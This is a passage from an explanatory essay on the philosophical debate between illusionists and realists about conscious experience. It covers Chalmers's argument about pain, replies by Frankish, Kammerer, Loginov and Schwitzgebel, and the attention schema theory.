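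In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish answers that objections of this kind assume what is in dispute. Everyone agrees that there is something called conscious experience, and the question is whether it has a felt quality or only seems to. François Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that defenders of Chalmers's argument can't adequately support its first premise. As Loginov explains, Kammerer thinks that appeals to the obvious work against philosophical doubts but not against science. For example, it once seemed obvious that any two events, wherever they are, either happen at the same moment or don't, but physicists gave this up when they accepted relativity. Loginov replies that relativity made predictions which later observations confirmed, and that illusionism has nothing comparable.

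Loginov thinks Chalmers's argument falls short for a different reason. A patient asked by a doctor what a pain feels like may say that it feels like something pricking him from inside. An illusionist can accept this description as a comparison between states that have certain causes and effects. Even philosophy students need some teaching to get the idea that there is also a private quality which no such comparison captures. So the first step, that people feel pain, is common sense, but Loginov doubts that the second is.

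Whether the argument works therefore depends on what "pain" means. If pain is a state that damage causes and that people try to end, illusionists can agree that people feel it, and the second step is false. If pain is the felt quality, the second step is true, but illusionists deny the first. Chalmers answers that the felt quality is what people in pain find obvious, and that this observation doesn't depend on any theory. He also says the datum is that people feel pain, not just that he is convinced he feels it.

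The arguments seem to run out here. An illusionist can explain why realists are so certain, and a realist can reply that explaining her certainty leaves out how a toothache feels. Chalmers thinks neither side has yet answered the charge of absurdity. Illusionists still need to show how a mind without felt qualities could be like *this*, and it isn't clear that a better theory of judgement would do so. Realists have to accept that they would claim to have their best evidence whichever view were true.

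It also matters how much an illusionist gives up. Frankish says that feels are real, but *Are Feels Real?* argues that he isn't entitled to, because if illusionism is true, talk of how pain feels is mistaken. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, addresses the worry that his view has objectionable consequences for ethics. If moral concern depends on the felt quality of pain, and there is none, a dentist might seem to have no reason to use an anaesthetic. But even on the strong illusionism that Chalmers describes, the patient's brain registers damage, evaluates it as bad and disposes her to make it stop. An illusionist can say that this is what people were concerned about all along, although many of them would not recognise their concern in that description.

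### A real experience, badly described

Realists can accept nearly everything in the attention schema theory without becoming illusionists. On this view, Bob really has an experience of the apple, the experience is a process in his brain, and the brain's model of that process is too simple to show that the process is physical. The model's simplicity explains why people find it hard to believe that experience is a brain process.

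Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, argues that illusionists reach a stronger conclusion only by including dubious features in the idea of consciousness. They assume that consciousness must be impossible to doubt or to explain in other terms, and then show that nothing is like that. One could argue in the same way that memories don't exist, because a memory must be an exact recording and brains don't make exact recordings. The sensible conclusion would be that memories are less exact than people supposed.

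Frankish responds by asking what is left once the dubious features have gone. If "felt quality" means only whatever brain state makes people think they have felt qualities, then realists are describing his quasi-phenomenal properties under another name. If it means something more, they should say what, and he doubts they can without returning to something science can't explain. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees that no middle position is stable, but he draws a different conclusion because he is an illusionist who rejects physicalism.

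A realist could point to examples instead of giving a definition. Toothaches, the taste of coffee and vivid dreams obviously share something that the growth of fingernails lacks, and "felt quality" can be a name for that, whatever it turns out to be. People named lightning this way long before they knew it was an electrical discharge. An illusionist may reply that what the examples share is the way introspection represents them. The disagreement is then partly about words, as Chalmers acknowledges when he compares different forms of illusionism.

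The dispute between realists and illusionists is only partly about words, because the comparison with lightning is incomplete. Someone who knew enough about electrical discharges could work out that there would be a flash and a bang, but even someone who knew everything about the activity in a patient's brain doesn't seem able to work out that it hurts. A realist can say this is to be expected if people know their pains through a model that leaves out the physics. An illusionist can say that such a model would also explain why people believe in the hurt. Both expect that disrupting Bob's attention schema would stop him from reporting an experience of the apple, so that result would not help decide between them.
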